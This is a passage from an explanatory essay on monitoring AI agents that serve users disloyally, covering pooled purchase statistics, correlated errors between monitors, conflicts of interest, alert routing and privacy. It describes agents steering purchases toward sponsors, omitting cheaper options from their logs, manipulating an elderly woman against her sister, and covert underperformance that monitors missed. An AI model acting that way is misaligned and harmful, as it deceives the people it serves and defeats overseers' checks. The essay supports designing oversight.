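Purchases are easier to pool than alerts, because nobody has to judge each one. Suppose a fair agent would choose a sponsor's product 40 percent of the time and a biased one 60 percent. In ten purchases, the biased agent would typically choose the sponsor's product six times. A fair agent would choose it six or more times in about 17 percent of sets of ten purchases, so a family that saw six such purchases would have no reason to complain.

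With 100 purchases, the chance that a fair agent would choose the sponsor at least 60 times falls to about one in 24,000. With 1,000 purchases, a fair agent would choose it about 400 times, give or take 30, and the chance of it reaching 600 is negligible. One household might take years to make 1,000 purchases, but 100 households together could make them in a few weeks.

The calculation assumes that a fair agent would choose the sponsor's kettles 40 percent of the time. If those kettles are better, a fair agent might choose them 60 percent of the time too. Larger samples do not correct a wrong expected rate. With a million purchases, even a half-point error in that rate would make a fair agent look biased beyond any doubt. The expected rate therefore has to come from a comparison, such as the agent's choices on the same requests with the sponsor's fee removed.

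Records kept for other purposes would also help, much as hospital bills revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported. Sellers have to account for the fees they pay, so a regulator could compare those accounts with the agent's purchases without relying on the agent's own log.

Pooling shows that an agent is biased but not which users it harmed. About 400 of the 600 sponsored purchases would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which 200 would not have. A regulator could still fine the company or order a small refund to everyone, which is more than most individual complaints would achieve. Neither remedy would help the woman whose agent has been telling her that her sister is tired of her.

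### How independent the second system is

If one monitor misses 10 percent of disloyal sessions, adding a second of the same quality seems to reduce the misses to 1 percent. A company could also cut false alarms by acting only when both monitors flag a session. Both calculations assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

If each monitor errs with probability *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both err on the same session is *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*). A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. The table applies this formula to the same 10 million sessions.

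| Correlation of errors | Disloyal sessions that both miss | Fair sessions that both flag | Share of joint alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 28 | about 2,000 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 55 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8% |

Even a modest correlation between two monitors' errors removes most of the reduction in false alarms from requiring both to flag a session. If their errors were independent, they would almost never both flag a fair session, so nearly every joint false alarm has a shared cause.

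Shared training is a likely source of such confusion. A monitor that is a copy of the agent will probably find the same sales talk reasonable, so it may approve a purchase for the same bad reason the agent made it. Models from different companies should differ more, but they learn from much of the same text, including flattering product reviews.

A company that owns both an agent and its monitor has a conflict of interest if it earns a fee when the agent completes a sale, because it also decides what the monitor looks for, how sensitive it is and who is told the results. Even without dishonesty, the company may assign its best engineers to fraud by strangers, which costs it money, and leave steering, which earns it money, for later. Pennsylvania's elder abuse law has a similar weakness, since it relies mostly on institutions' own staff to report abuse.

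Two monitors can also miss the same problem because they read the same record. If the agent's log lists three insurance policies and omits the cheap one, a second monitor that reads the log is no more likely to notice the omission than the first. An observer that searches the market independently could find the missing policy, even if it were a much weaker model. For the same reason, a neighbour who hears shouting adds more evidence than another nurse who sees the same bruise.

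Companies have begun to let outsiders examine their monitoring. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. One reason to want such checks is that OpenAI reported the same month, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The outside assessors can test whether a monitor works, but their role does not include receiving alerts about individual cases, such as one woman's insurance.

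### Who gets the alert

No public agency is responsible for reports about disloyal agents, so an alert would have to go elsewhere. The company that runs the agent can act fastest, because it can suspend the agent and read its full record, but it also has the most to lose from admitting the fault. A relative cares more about the woman but can't investigate, and will soon stop reading the alerts if eleven in twelve are false. The relative may also have set up the agent to serve her own interests.

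Where an alert goes should depend on the type of failure. A purchase that breaks a limit can go straight to the woman and the contact she has chosen, because either of them can check it against the limit. A statistical pattern should go to a regulator, who can rerun the requests without the fee. A settings change that sends money to a nephew should go to the bank, which can hold the payment. Alerts about isolation are the hardest to place, but a visiting nurse may be the best recipient because she can find out whether the woman is lonely without proving that the agent caused it.

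Monitoring an agent also reduces the privacy of the person it is meant to protect. To judge whether an agent is discouraging a woman from seeing her sister, the monitor has to read what she tells the agent about her sister, along with what she says about her medical appointments, her debts and anything else. If the same system also looks for threats and crimes, it may report her to the police. The woman in Florida thought she was writing a diary. People who know they are being monitored may confide less in the agent, as some mothers tell doctors less, and the agent then becomes less useful to them.

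A designer can reduce this loss of privacy by letting each monitor read only what it needs. For the pooled test, the regulator needs a few facts about each purchase, such as the type of product, the price and whether the seller paid a fee, but not the buyer's name. A check on spending limits needs only the limits and the payments. Only the search for manipulation requires the conversations, and that monitor could run on the woman's own device and send out a short alert without the text. OpenAI already does something similar when it alerts parents, who receive only the information they need to keep their child safe and do not get access to the child's conversations.

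Someone still has to consent to the monitoring. A woman in the early stages of dementia can write down which monitors she wants, who should receive their alerts and which subjects they should leave alone. If she waits too long, the decision will probably fall to whoever manages her affairs, and if that is the nephew, he can refuse the monitor on the grounds of her privacy.
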